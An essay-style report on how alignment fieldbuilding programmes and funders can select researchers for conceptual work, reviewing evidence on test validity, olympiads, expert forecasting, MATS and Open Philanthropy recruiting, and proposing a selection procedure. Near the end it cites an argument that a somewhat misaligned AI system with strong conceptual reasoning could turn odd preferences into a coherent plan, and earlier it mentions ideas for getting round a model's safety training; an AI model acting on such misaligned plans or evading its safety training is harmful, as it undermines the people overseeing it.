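Other psychologists reject this. Ones and Viswesvaran, in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, defend corrections in studies of current employees. Cucina and Hayes, in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, cite an older analysis in which cognitive tests had nearly the same uncorrected correlations in studies that followed applicants (0.23) and studies of current employees (0.21). If selection had narrowed the range of scores much more in one kind of study, the correlations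 should have differed more. Sackett and colleagues reply that the effect is large among current employees only if the employer hired a tenth of applicants or fewer, by a method that correlated above 0.7 with the test. They think few employers fit that description. Two years later, several of Sackett's critics were still defending cognitive tests in Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues' *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (2025).

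The disagreement is partly about which group of people the estimate should describe. Cucina and Hayes note that employment offices used Hunter's test to advise unemployed people on which jobs to try, so the relevant pool was roughly the whole American workforce. A programme that chooses among people who already have good degrees needs the correlation within that narrower pool, which is lower. The revised figures are probably the better guide for this purpose, though some will be a little too low because they are uncorrected.

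But a research programme that studies its own fellows resembles the exception Sackett and colleagues allow for, because it admits few people and may choose them largely by the test it wants to evaluate. If it admits the top 15% on a test that correlates at 0.4 with later research, the correlation among those admitted is only about 0.19.

### Good at the job according to whom?

The same test can look mediocre or excellent depending on how job performance is measured. Cucina and Hayes report results for three such measures. The tests in the bottom row use formal logic and are the closest of these to tests of conceptual reasoning.

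| Reasoning test | Supervisor's rating | Performance in training | Simulated work tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verbal | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Quantitative | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Logic-based | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

These figures are all corrected, including for range restriction, and critics of those corrections would put them lower. The gap between the columns would remain, because it also appears in the uncorrected data, where the logic-based tests correlated 0.17 with supervisors' ratings and 0.46 with simulated tasks.

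Supervisors may not notice how well people reason, or may not much care. Or simulated tasks may be enough like tests that people who are good at tests do well on both. Sackett and colleagues point out that people make their best effort while someone watches them for an hour, whereas a job also depends on how hard they work in an ordinary week. Both explanations are probably partly right. The uncorrected correlation between supervisors' ratings and performance on simulated tasks was only about 0.2, so an employer has to decide which to predict.

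The results for training are more encouraging for a fellowship that mainly teaches. Sackett and colleagues, who want to give cognitive ability less weight in hiring, accept that it is still the best available predictor when training is long and expensive. They add that nobody has yet checked whether that evidence has the same problem with corrections.

### Entrance exams and doctoral research

Universities have used the GRE in graduate admissions long enough to compare scores with students' later work. Kuncel, Hezlett and Ones (2001), in *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Predictive Validity of the Graduate Record Examinations*, combined data on 82,659 students. After corrections, scores on the general sections correlated at between 0.3 and 0.4 with graduate school grades, but at only about 0.1 with the amount of research students produced. The subject tests predicted research output better,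 with a correlation of about 0.2. Job-knowledge tests have a similar advantage over general tests in hiring.

Two 2017 studies of biomedical doctoral students had more negative results. At Vanderbilt University, Moneta-Koehler and colleagues found that GRE scores predicted grades moderately well, but not who would finish the degree or how many first-author papers a student would publish. At the University of North Carolina, Hall, O'Connell and Cook found no link between GRE scores and publications, but the most productive students had the strongest letters of recommendation when they applied.

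Both studies covered only admitted students, whom the university had chosen partly on their scores, so they could have missed a real correlation among applicants. But selection affected the letters too, and they still had some predictive value. Their writers had often watched the student do research, which makes a good letter rather like a report on a long work sample. All these results measure research by counting papers, so they could undervalue a student who spends four years working out why a popular concept is confused and who may publish only one.

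### Very able teenagers

Differences in ability seem to matter even among very able people, although some believe that above a certain level only drive and luck do. If they were right, no reasoning test could help a programme choose among applicants who are all bright. The best evidence against their view comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in 1971 and gave the SAT to children of about 12 or 13. Because the SAT is meant for 17-year-olds, it can separate children who would all get nearly full marks on a test for their own age.

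Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008), in *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, followed 1,586 of these children, all in the top 1% for their age, for more than 25 years. Their measure of success was having at least one scientific publication or patent. Even within this group, people who had scored higher on the mathematics section as children were more likely to succeed, and this held among those whose highest degree was a doctorate. However, publishing one paper is a low bar, and scores at 13 may also reflect an early interest in science.

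International Mathematical Olympiad scores come from an even more select group. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, followed all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000. Contestants attempt six problems worth seven points each. The average score was 16 out of 42, so few people came near the maximum.

Agarwal and Gaule measured success by doctorates, publications, citations and honours in mathematics. Among contestants from the same country and year, each extra point scored was associated with a 1 percentage point higher chance of a mathematics doctorate, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. A score 11 points higher, which is one standard deviation, therefore corresponds to a chance of a doctorate about 11 percentage points higher. That is substantial, since about 22% of all contestants earned one. Points on the hardest problems predicted success more strongly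 than points on the easy ones.

The differences are larger at the very top, where a gold medallist was fifty times as likely to win the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, as someone with a doctorate from one of the ten leading departments. This figure rests on roughly ten winners, about 0.2% of the contestants. *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024) used a wider set of 126 science prizes. About one in 56 gold medallists in mathematics won at least one, compared with one in 862 undergraduates from Caltech, the most successful university on this measure.

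Those odds are remarkable, but 55 of the 56 gold medallists didn't win a prize, and about 95% of prizewinners had never competed in any of the five science olympiads studied. A funder who backed only medallists would find an unusually strong group but would miss most of the best scientists. Biology olympiad contestants won none of the prizes and chemistry olympiad contestants won one, so the mathematics result may not extend to other tests for gifted people.

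Success depended on opportunity too. Contestants from low-income countries produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations than contestants from rich countries with the same score. Some may have preferred other careers, and others may have lacked a good university. A programme that judged its entrance test by publications would count these people as cases where the test failed.

Agarwal and Gaule note that Olympiad contestants have a few hours to solve problems with known solutions, while research also involves forming concepts and hypotheses. This is a reason for caution about using the scores to predict conceptual work. The scores still predict research performance in mathematics, but there a proof settles whether an idea worked.

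### Can researchers tell which idea will work?

A more direct approach is to test judgment about research itself. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave experts descriptions of two ideas with the same goal, such as two ways to get round an AI model's safety training, and asked which had performed better in published experiments. Five researchers familiar with the topic judged each of the 45 pairs, spending about nine minutes per pair.

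The five experts' majority vote was correct for 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), which is about chance. With so few pairs, the majority's true accuracy could be from about 35% to 63%. The experts might also have done better on a broader set of pairs, since Wen and colleagues describe these 45 as challenging.

The experts' other results were little or no better than chance. Individuals agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time, but five people tossing coins would do so 69% of the time. Wen and colleagues also picked the most accurate expert on each topic after the fact, and these experts got 60% right. The best of five coin-tossers on each topic would average nearly 70%. The test therefore provides no evidence that some of these researchers had better judgment than others, though it was too short to rule this out.

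The task isn't pure luck. An AI model that Wen and colleagues trained on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs got 64.4% of the same pairs right and 77% of a much larger set. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports 77.1% accuracy on other pairs with a far smaller model. The descriptions must contain useful clues that the experts overlooked or weighed badly. Wen and colleagues found that people often chose the more mathematical idea when it was the worse one, much as the forecasting tournament's raters overrated long explanations.

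Programmes could use such pairs to test applicants, but the test would have to be long. Someone whose true accuracy is 60% will score between about 50% and 70% on most sets of 100 pairs, and 100 pairs take 15 hours at nine minutes each.

Experts in other fields do no better at this kind of prediction. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) asked 15 practitioners with at least two years' experience of running A/B tests to predict the results of 50 such tests, in which a company shows different versions of a product to randomly chosen users. The practitioners were right 48.5% of the time, and 49.3% when they were highly confident. A majority vote got only 24 right, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

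Scores for single ideas predict the quality of the finished research no better than choices between two ideas do. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested 43 ideas for improving AI models' results by changing the instructions the models receive. Experts had written 19 of the ideas and an AI system 24, and reviewers had already scored them all out of 10. Si and colleagues randomly assigned each idea to a researcher, who spent about 100 hours carrying it out and wrote a short paper. New reviewers then scored the results without knowing where each idea came from.

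The AI system's ideas had an average overall score of 5.4 beforehand, against 4.6 for the experts' ideas. Afterwards, the AI system's ideas averaged 3.4 and the experts' averaged 4.0. For selection, it matters more whether the ideas that looked best beforehand were still the best afterwards.

| Correlation between scores before and after | Experts' ideas | AI system's ideas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | −0.08 | −0.02 |
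| Excitement | 0.21 | −0.32 |
| Effectiveness | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Overall | 0.16 | −0.09 |

These correlations are close to zero, but they come from only 19 ideas. The true correlation, estimated at 0.16, could plausibly be anywhere from −0.3 to 0.6, and disagreement between reviewers would have lowered the estimate. The reviewers' comments are more informative. Many reviewers had scored an idea on the assumption that it would work. One gave a favourable opinion of a proposal "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough", and noted that they might easily fail. After the work was done, reviewers also noticed missing comparisons and high costs that hardly anyone had mentioned when reviewing the proposals.

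Programmes that ask applicants for a research proposal face the same problem. They can tell from the proposal whether the applicant writes clearly and knows the field, but they should be much less sure that the most exciting proposal will lead to the best work. The evidence is harder to apply to conceptual proposals. Carrying out a conceptual project mostly means thinking the argument through, and a reviewer can do some of that in advance, but no experiment will later show that the reviewer got it wrong.

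Another option is to watch people do research. *TasteVal* (2026) gave experts from OpenAI, Oxford and elsewhere a research problem, a fixed amount of time and computing power, and the same AI model to write their code. The experts chose the experiments and interpreted the results without AI help. Because the model writes the code, programming skill matters much less, and the score depends more on what people decided to try. *TasteVal* used the experts as a standard for AI systems, so it doesn't show whether their scores predict careers. A version for conceptual research could let an AI model look up the literature and polish the prose while the applicant decides which objections deserve attention.

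### Reasoning tests anyone can buy

Ready-made tests are much cheaper than any of this. The Watson-Glaser Critical Thinking Appraisal, which many law firms use, covers inference, hidden assumptions, deduction, interpretation and the evaluation of arguments, which all sound like parts of conceptual reasoning. In the section on evaluating arguments, however, candidates must treat every argument as true and decide only whether it is important and directly relevant to the question. An important, relevant objection would therefore count as strong even if it were false. In LMCA's terms, these questions come closer to testing an objection's centrality than whether it succeeds.

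The LSAT's logic questions about flaws and assumptions in arguments are more demanding, and the exam is hard enough to distinguish between applicants to selective law schools. However, its main use is to predict law school grades. Practice also raises scores, so a programme that used the exam would partly measure who had prepared.

The cognitive reflection test has the lowest ceiling of these tests. It has three questions. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the test-taker has to work out the price of the ball. The answer is 5 cents, though 10 is tempting. When Shane Frederick introduced the test in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (2005), 48% of the students tested at MIT got all three questions right. Many applicants to an alignment programme will also have seen the questions before, and the test can't rank applicants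 who all get full marks.

Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak built a much broader test, described in *The Rationality Quotient* (2016), to measure what intelligence tests leave out. It has 20 parts and takes up to three hours. It covers reasoning about probability and evidence, overconfidence, and beliefs that get in the way of clear thinking, such as superstition and conspiracy theories. But they designed it to distinguish people in the general population, and few applicants for alignment research will lose marks for superstition. Applicants who have read a popular book on cognitive biases will also recognise many of the problems.

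A programme could use any of these tests to screen out weak reasoners. To rank the strong ones, it would need problems that most of them fail, as in the olympiad. All four tests have an answer key, so they can include only questions that somebody has already settled. None of them requires people to choose a question or propose a definition.

### No agreed measure of success

Even with an ideal test, a programme would have nothing solid to compare the scores with, because the usual measures of success fit conceptual alignment work badly. Publications and citations depend on fashion and, as with the olympiad contestants, on opportunity. *IdeaTaste* (2026), which scores AI systems on how well they predict what researchers go on to study, warns that matching a community's choices is not the same as doing better science. Jobs and grants depend on the opinions of the people who award them.

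That leaves expert ratings of the work itself. Suppose a test's true correlation with the quality of people's research is 0.5, which would be higher than for any method in the first table. Suppose also that the test has a reliability of 0.7 and the ratings 0.5, which is fairly generous for such a contestable subject. The observed correlation across all applicants would then be 0.30. If the programme admitted the top 15% on the test, the correlation among the fellows would be about 0.13, and the programme would need more than 400 fellows to have a good chance of distinguishing that correlation from zero.

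More raters and more fellows would solve the statistical problem, but not the problem of who the raters should be. If the people who wrote the test also judge the research, the test may predict their ratings very well simply because applicants who share their taste do well on both. Choosing outsiders means deciding which outsiders understand the subject, and alignment researchers don't agree on that, or even on how much conceptual work matters. Two funders who disagree on these questions could give the same test to the same applicants, follow them for five years, and reach opposite conclusions about whether it had picked the right people.

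## How far should hiring and fieldbuilding rely on these measures?

If a programme with more applicants than places drops an imperfect test, it will have to rely on something else, such as a CV or an informal conversation, which may predict even less. How much weight a measure deserves depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Letting the wrong person into an online reading group does almost no harm, but hiring the wrong person can waste a year's salary and a lot of a senior researcher's time.

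### How programmes choose now

For the cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS asked applicants to describe their background, name two referees, write two answers of about 200 to 600 words and take a 20-minute reasoning test. Applicants for empirical research who passed this stage then took one or two standard assessments of coding and "research taste". The coding assessment takes three to five hours. Applicants then rank the projects they would like to join. The mentors who lead those projects read the applications, often hold interviews or set work tests, and rank the applicants. MATS makes offers by matching the two sets of rankings, and it accepts about 4 to 7% of applicants.

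Little of this tests conceptual reasoning directly. The 20-minute test covers numbers, probability and spatial reasoning, but not arguments. Applicants to the theory track, which presumably includes much of the conceptual work, skip the standard assessment of research taste and go straight to the mentors. So if anyone checks whether these applicants can find the premise an argument needs, it is probably a mentor reading their written answers.

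Mentors know what their own projects need, but they may want quite different people. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes an applicant who interviewed with twelve mentors in 2024 and received offers from five. The other seven may simply have found someone who suited their project better. Still, if the applicant had interviewed with only two of the twelve, chosen at random, the chance of getting no offer would have been about one in three.

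Employers rely more on work samples. Muehlhauser's *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* describes how Open Philanthropy, a large funder of alignment research, recruited research analysts. Open Philanthropy has since changed its name to Coefficient Giving and shortened the process. The right-hand column shows the steps it now lists for most roles.

| | Analysts in 2018 | Most roles now |
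| --- | --- | --- |
| Work tests | Three, paid | One or two, paid |
| Marking | Without the applicant's name | Mostly without the applicant's name |
| Interviews | One, usually remote | Several, or an interview day |
| Trial | Three months, paid, for 12 people | None listed |

The 2018 trial was expensive. Open Philanthropy hired four of the 12 participants, plus a fifth applicant who had done so well on the work tests that it didn't require a trial. Employing 12 people for three months takes 36 months of pay, or nine months for each person hired from the trial. Open Philanthropy also offered three months' severance to anyone it turned down at the end, which could have added another 24 months of pay. However, the trial also produced some useful work.

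Even so, the staff usually couldn't tell who would suit the job until about two months into the trial. Muehlhauser doubted that they could tell in less than four to six weeks. One reason was that Open Philanthropy had never done much of the work, so it couldn't show people what a finished piece should look like. Conceptual research often has the same problem.

Open Philanthropy's work tests involved a trade-off between fairness and similarity to the job. It borrowed some from GiveWell, a charity evaluator that had refined them over several years. These seemed fair and reliably informative, but they weren't very similar to the job. A new test that simulated evaluating a grant was more similar, but it may have favoured people who already knew particular ideas. Muehlhauser expected that getting the tests right could take several more rounds of trials.

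Coefficient Giving still relies on such tests. According to its *Our Approach to Recruiting a Strong Team* (2026), a test might take an applicant five hours, and a full round might take a week to mark. Language models have made writing skill harder to assess, so the recruiters now put more effort into tests of judgment in complicated situations and are trying formats such as video. GiveWell uses its work sample even earlier, giving applicants a two-hour trial of how they reason through a complex task before any conversation with a recruiter (*GiveWell hiring operations round*).

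These procedures are sensible, and probably better than most employers'. But none of these accounts includes a correlation between applicants' marks and the quality of their later work, so outsiders can't tell how much weight to give the marks.

### What a modest correlation buys

Suppose 100 people apply for ten places and the programme admits the ten with the highest test scores. If scores follow a bell curve, those ten will average about 1.73 standard deviations above all the applicants. Their expected advantage in later research is smaller, because the test predicts research imperfectly:

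$$\text{advantage} = 1.73 \times \text{correlation between test and later research}$$

With a correlation of 0.3, about what cognitive tests achieve in ordinary jobs, the advantage is about 0.5 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.5, higher than any hiring method reviewed earlier achieves, it is about 0.9. Either would be a large improvement on random selection, since the average person admitted would be better than about 70% of applicants in the first case and 81% in the second.

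The same tests are much worse at finding the very best people. The table shows how many of the ten best future researchers would get in, on average, depending on how many of the 100 the programme admitted.

| Places | Chosen by lot | Test with a correlation of 0.3 | Test with a correlation of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 30 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 7.1 | 8.4 |
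| 67 | 6.7 | 8.4 | 9.3 |

If a test with a correlation of 0.3 were used to fill ten places, only about one in five of the ten best applicants would get in, and about three of the ten people admitted would turn out worse than the average applicant. With a correlation of 0.5, about one in three of the ten best would get in, and one or two of those admitted would turn out worse than the average applicant.

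A rejection is therefore weak evidence about any individual. Muehlhauser suspected that several of the people Open Philanthropy turned down could excel there later. MATS encourages people to reapply and routinely accepts some who have applied many times. These applicants may have improved between attempts, or they may have been good enough all along and then had some luck. MATS could find out which is more common by having the same markers score old and new applications together, with the dates removed.

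### How many markers to use

If applicants write essays instead of answering questions with an answer key, the programme also has to decide how many people should mark each one. The formula given earlier for averaging several raters, which psychologists call the Spearman-Brown formula, can be rearranged to give the number of markers $k$ needed for a target reliability $R$, when two markers' scores correlate at $r$:

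$$k = \frac{R\,(1-r)}{r\,(1-R)}$$

When forecasters in the Good Judgment Project rated each other's explanations, their ratings correlated at 0.33. At that level of agreement, a programme would need about eight markers to reach a reliability of 0.8 (0.8 × 0.67 ÷ (0.33 × 0.2) ≈ 8).

But the eighth marker adds much less than the second. Suppose one marker's scores correlate at 0.3 with applicants' later research.

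| Markers | Reliability | Correlation with later research | Advantage of the ten chosen from 100 (standard deviations) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.74 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.81 |

Even an infinite number of markers would raise the correlation only to 0.52, so it makes sense to give every essay two markers and save additional markers for essays near the cutoff. If each marking takes 15 minutes, eight markers for each of 100 essays would take 200 hours. Two markers for every essay and six more for the 30 closest to the cutoff would take 95 hours.

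Extra markers don't help with mistakes that they all share, such as overrating fluent writing.

### Different decisions need different evidence

Markers can use the same test more confidently to screen out weak work than to pick the best. If a programme rejects the bottom third of its 100 applicants on a test with a correlation of 0.3, it loses one or two of the best ten on average. At 0.5, it loses fewer than one. The loss may be smaller, since poor reasoning is easier to spot than excellent reasoning. Screening cuts the number of essays to mark by a third.

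A course that is inexpensive to run can admit a large share of its applicants. Admitting half would include about seven of the best ten, even with the weaker test. Some training is so short that selection isn't worth the trouble. The self-explanation booklet that helped mathematics students read proofs took 15 minutes, so a programme could give it to everyone who applies.

Employers need more evidence than a test score before making a costly hire. They can use a work sample to choose finalists, but a few hours is too short to show whether someone picks good questions or drops a bad idea in time. In *More on Deferral*, Coefficient Giving's Alex Lawsen called the process used in a 2026 recruitment round "a very good simulation of (parts of) the job", and the qualification "parts of" is important. *From job posting to hire* recommends weighting the evaluation most heavily toward whatever will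 take up most of the person's time. That works well for many jobs, but a conceptual researcher might spend one week choosing a question and the rest of the year working on it, and the choice may matter most.

The role also affects how much an employer should care about that choice. *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers* argued that independent alignment researchers need to be exceptionally good at the philosophy of science, partly because the field has no settled methods. In the discussion that followed, its author conceded that someone who joins a team with a clear agenda needs this skill far less. A laboratory that hires someone to carry out a senior researcher's plan can therefore reasonably put more weight on coding and care than a funder that supports someone to work alone for two years.

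Random errors in individual marks matter less when organisers judge a whole programme, because they compare averages and the errors mostly cancel out. A comparison using a test with a reliability of only 0.5 can still work, but it needs about twice as many participants as one using a perfect test. Shared errors are the bigger danger. If a seminar teaches its participants to write the way its organisers do, and the organisers then mark the essays, the seminar will look successful whether or not anyone reasons better.

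### What can go wrong, and what it costs to prevent

#### Coaching

Once a test matters, people prepare for it. MATS tells applicants that its reasoning test needs no specialised preparation, but they may not believe this. Coefficient Giving sometimes reuses work tests from year to year, although it may give repeat applicants a new one. Reusing tests saves a lot of effort, but somebody may pass the questions on.

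The organisers can write new questions for each round and publish one worked example, so that people without well-connected friends also know what to expect. New material takes a lot of expert time, though. If eight experts each spent ten minutes on each of thirty new objections like those in LMCA, they would need 40 hours in total, not counting the time to write the objections. LMCA isn't public, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that people have to ask Redwood Research for access. A programme that uses some of its arguments would have to keep them private too.

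AI is now the most convenient source of coaching. Supervising a short part of the test over video makes AI harder to use, but it takes staff time and is awkward for people in distant time zones. The organisers could also allow AI and set a task that people can't do well with AI alone.

#### Favouring work that is easy to see

MATS advises applicants to publish blog posts, build a track record, get references and make contacts in the alignment community. This is good advice because such evidence helps mentors choose, but it favours people who have the time and confidence to write in public. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* says the programme welcomes talented people whom traditional pipelines may overlook, and these people often have the least evidence of this kind.

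It is hard to tell from Open Philanthropy's figures whether this is happening. Of the 58 applicants who did best on its work tests in 2018, 90% had heard of the job from several sources in its existing networks, and none had come through "cold" outreach. But Muehlhauser doesn't give the same figures for all applicants, so people in those networks may have done better on the tests or may just have applied in larger numbers. About 40% of all applicants needed a US visa, compared with 30% of the best 58, but that gap is small enough to be due to chance.

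Programmes can reduce this bias by marking a work sample before anyone looks at the CV, so that people with no publications get the same chance to show what they can do. Markers then have to read many essays by people they could have ruled out in a minute from a CV, which is one reason to put a short automatic test first. The work sample task should also include all the background it requires, even though this makes it longer to read. Otherwise it will favour people who already know the arguments, as Open Philanthropy's grant exercise may have done.

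#### Rewarding one's own side

Suppose most of a programme's markers believe that advanced AI will seek power by default. They may find an objection to this view weak because they have heard it before, and overlook the same weakness in an argument for it. Applicants who share the markers' views will then seem to reason better, and will become the markers in a few years.

Organisers can test whether markers reward agreement by writing two critiques with the same flaw, one attacking the markers' view and one defending it, and giving each marker one of the two at random. If the critique defending their view gets higher marks on average, the markers are rewarding agreement. It is difficult to write two equally flawed critiques, so organisers would need several pairs to be sure.

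The best way to guard against markers sharing a mistake is to recruit half of them from people who disagree with the programme's founders. Such a panel will agree less, which makes the process look worse. If the correlation between two markers fell from 0.33 to 0.25, a programme would need 12 markers instead of eight to reach a reliability of 0.8. Paying for the extra four is still better than relying on eight who agree because they are wrong in the same way.

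#### Losing unusual people

Averaging markers' scores helps applicants whom everyone quite likes. An applicant who gets 9 out of 10 from one marker and 3 from another will lose to one who gets two 7s, even though the first marker may have understood something the second missed. One remedy is to let each marker guarantee an interview to one applicant, whatever the others think. This takes about an hour per marker, and some markers will use their guarantee on applicants who share their pet interests.

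Another is to draw a few places by lot from the applicants just below the cutoff. Suppose a programme gives eight of its ten places to the top eight applicants and draws the other two from the next twenty. The group's expected quality drops by only about 0.02 standard deviations if the test correlates with quality at 0.3, and by 0.04 if it correlates at 0.5. The drop is small because the test can barely distinguish the tenth applicant from the twentieth. The person who came ninth may still find the lottery unfair, so the organisers should announce it in advance.

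### Open admission or strict selection?

People who favour open admission can point out that strict selection misses many of the best future researchers. They can also argue that working with someone for two months shows far more about them than any test, so the best way to find good researchers is to let many people try. Strict selection also wastes applicants' time. If 100 people each spend five hours applying for ten places, that is 50 hours for every place filled.

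The main argument against admitting more people is that resources are scarce. MATS gives each fellow a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 worth of computing, housing, food and a mentor's time. There might be enough money for ten times as many fellows, but there probably aren't enough good mentors. Participants also learn from each other, so admitting weaker people could make the programme worse for the strong ones. It also may not be kind to admit people to a career that has no jobs for most of them. Even the small, carefully chosen group in Open Philanthropy's trial found it more stressful than the organisers had expected.

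The two sides also disagree about how much harm weak work does. Open admission costs only money if researchers ignore bad arguments, but if they often can't tell bad arguments from good ones, a lot of confident, mediocre work will use up their attention and may mislead them. This is close to Yudkowsky's fear about spending a billion dollars on the field. Expert reviewers disagree so often that this fear can't be dismissed. Their disagreement also counts against strict selection, because people who can't recognise good work can't pick out good applicants either.

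Programmes can open their cheap stages, such as reading groups, short courses and exercises with an answer key, to nearly everyone, and select more strictly as the cost per place rises. This works only if people can advance on the strength of their work in the cheap stages. If a fellowship still selects mainly on CVs and references, doing well in an open course will do little to help someone get in.

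### What AI changes

AI systems do best on problems whose answers can be checked. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that its model scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems with definite answers. A programme that chose people mainly for their ability to solve such problems would gain an ability it could already get from an AI subscription.

The same pattern appears within the Conceptual Reasoning Index. As of August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the index's decision-theory questions correctly. These questions have right answers, even though they involve philosophically strange situations, such as dealing with an exact copy of oneself. Cooper and colleagues found that the best models still scored well below the ceiling for rating arguments and for consistency.

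Newer models are stronger, but they still have trouble with less clearly defined work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own research and operations. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two models that lead Epoch's index of general capabilities.

People who can judge unchecked arguments are more valuable for now, because a model can write fifty objections to a safety proposal in a few minutes and somebody has to work out which ones matter. This advantage may not last. Models' scores are rising, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expect models to start reaching the ceiling on argument rating around August 2027. They think that once models can do this work as well as human experts, AI's output might dwarf what people produce without AI.

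A model that reached that ceiling would match one small panel's ratings of short objections. It might still be bad at choosing a research direction, or at noticing that a whole debate rests on a muddled concept. Somebody would also have to decide whether to trust the panel. But if a programme selects people only for how well they rate objections, that skill could lose much of its value within a couple of years.

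How much this matters depends on how long the investment takes to produce results. A 12-week fellowship in 2027 can still benefit from people who are good at judging arguments, but a doctoral scholarship starting that year may not produce a trained researcher until 2032. For long investments, it makes more sense to look for people who find good questions, notice when a definition no longer captures what people care about, and resist persuasive answers they don't understand. Unfortunately, existing tests measure these abilities worst.

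Developers' choices will affect the timing too. Some alignment researchers want AI companies to speed up progress in conceptual reasoning relative to other abilities, so that AI can help with safety. williawa (2026) replies in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* that weakness at conceptual reasoning is a large part of why current AI systems are safe, because a somewhat misaligned system needs this ability to turn its odd preferences into a coherent plan. If developers accept this argument and hold back, skill at conceptual reasoning will stay scarce for longer; otherwise it may become plentiful sooner than the present trend suggests.

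A fieldbuilder can't settle that dispute, but can give each year's test to the best available model. If the model beats nearly all the applicants, the programme should ask whether it still needs that skill from people. The test might still reveal something useful about applicants, as mental arithmetic does even though calculators are better at it, but the programme would need separate evidence for that.

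### A selection procedure

Here is one way to choose ten fellows for conceptual research from 100 applicants. The numbers are rough, and a programme with more applicants could scale them up.

1. **Decide what counts as success.** Before applications open, the organisers write down one main outcome, such as the quality of a piece of research a year later as rated by an outside panel. They also fix how much each stage will count.
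2. **Screen everyone with a short test.** Applicants spend 45 minutes, supervised over video and without AI, on 20 short arguments. About half are sound, and the others have a planted flaw that the applicant must identify. The programme drops only the lowest third.
3. **Set a paid critique.** The remaining 67 people get two hours and a two-page argument on an unfamiliar subject, with all the background they need. They say which claim the argument depends on most, give their best objection, write the author's best reply and judge what is left of the objection. Two markers from different camps score each critique without seeing the name or CV. Six more mark the thirty critiques closest to the cutoff for an interview. At 15 minutes each, this takes about 79 hours.
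4. **Interview 28 people with AI in the room.** Everyone gets the same new argument and a set of objections written by an AI model. They have an hour to say which objections succeed, explain why, and propose a question worth working on next. Two interviewers score the answers separately against a guide before they discuss them.
5. **Offer eight places by rank and two by lot.** The organisers combine the scores using the weights they fixed at the start. The top eight get places, and the other two places go to people drawn at random from the remaining twenty.

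The marking and interviews would take about 135 hours, or 13 to 14 hours per place. That is small compared with the $43,200 in stipend and computing that MATS provides each fellow.

An employer should replace the last step with a paid trial of about two months for two or three finalists. It should first show them finished work and explain how it will judge theirs, since the lack of both caused trouble in 2018. If no suitable work exists, a senior researcher should produce a sample before the trial begins, and if nobody can, the employer probably doesn't yet know what it is hiring for.

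#### Records to keep

The programme needs to save all applicants' scores at each stage, including those of people it rejects. It should keep each marker's scores from before any discussion and note which camp the marker belongs to. It should also record who had applied before, what AI help it allowed, and how the best current model did on the same tasks.

A year later, the organisers ask all 100 applicants to spend a paid day on the same open-ended conceptual problem. The outside panel rates the work without knowing who became a fellow. If paying everyone is too expensive, the organisers should choose some of the rejected applicants at random rather than ask those who stayed in touch, who are probably the most committed.

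The rejected applicants are the most informative group. Suppose the true correlation between selection scores and later work is 0.3 across all 100 applicants. Among the ten with the highest scores, who are admitted, it would be only about 0.13, and with so few people the observed correlation could easily be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.7. Among the ninety who are rejected, it would be about 0.26, and the observed correlation would usually be between 0.05 and 0.44. After five rounds, that second range would narrow to between about 0.17 and 0.34, which is precise enough to act on. The organisers should analyse the two groups separately anyway, since fellows' later work also reflects what the fellowship taught them.

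The lottery also provides a randomised test of the fellowship, if the organisers compare the later work of applicants who won a place by lot with the work of those who lost. Two winners a year are too few to show much. After ten rounds, comparing 20 winners with 180 losers would usually detect an effect of about two thirds of a standard deviation. Several programmes that pooled their lotteries could reach that sample size in two or three years.

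The organisers should also decide in advance what would make them drop a stage. For example, if after five rounds the interview scores don't improve on predictions from the critique scores alone, dropping the interviews could save interviewers 56 hours a year. Programmes tend to keep interviews regardless of the evidence, because interviewers feel sure they can recognise strong candidates.
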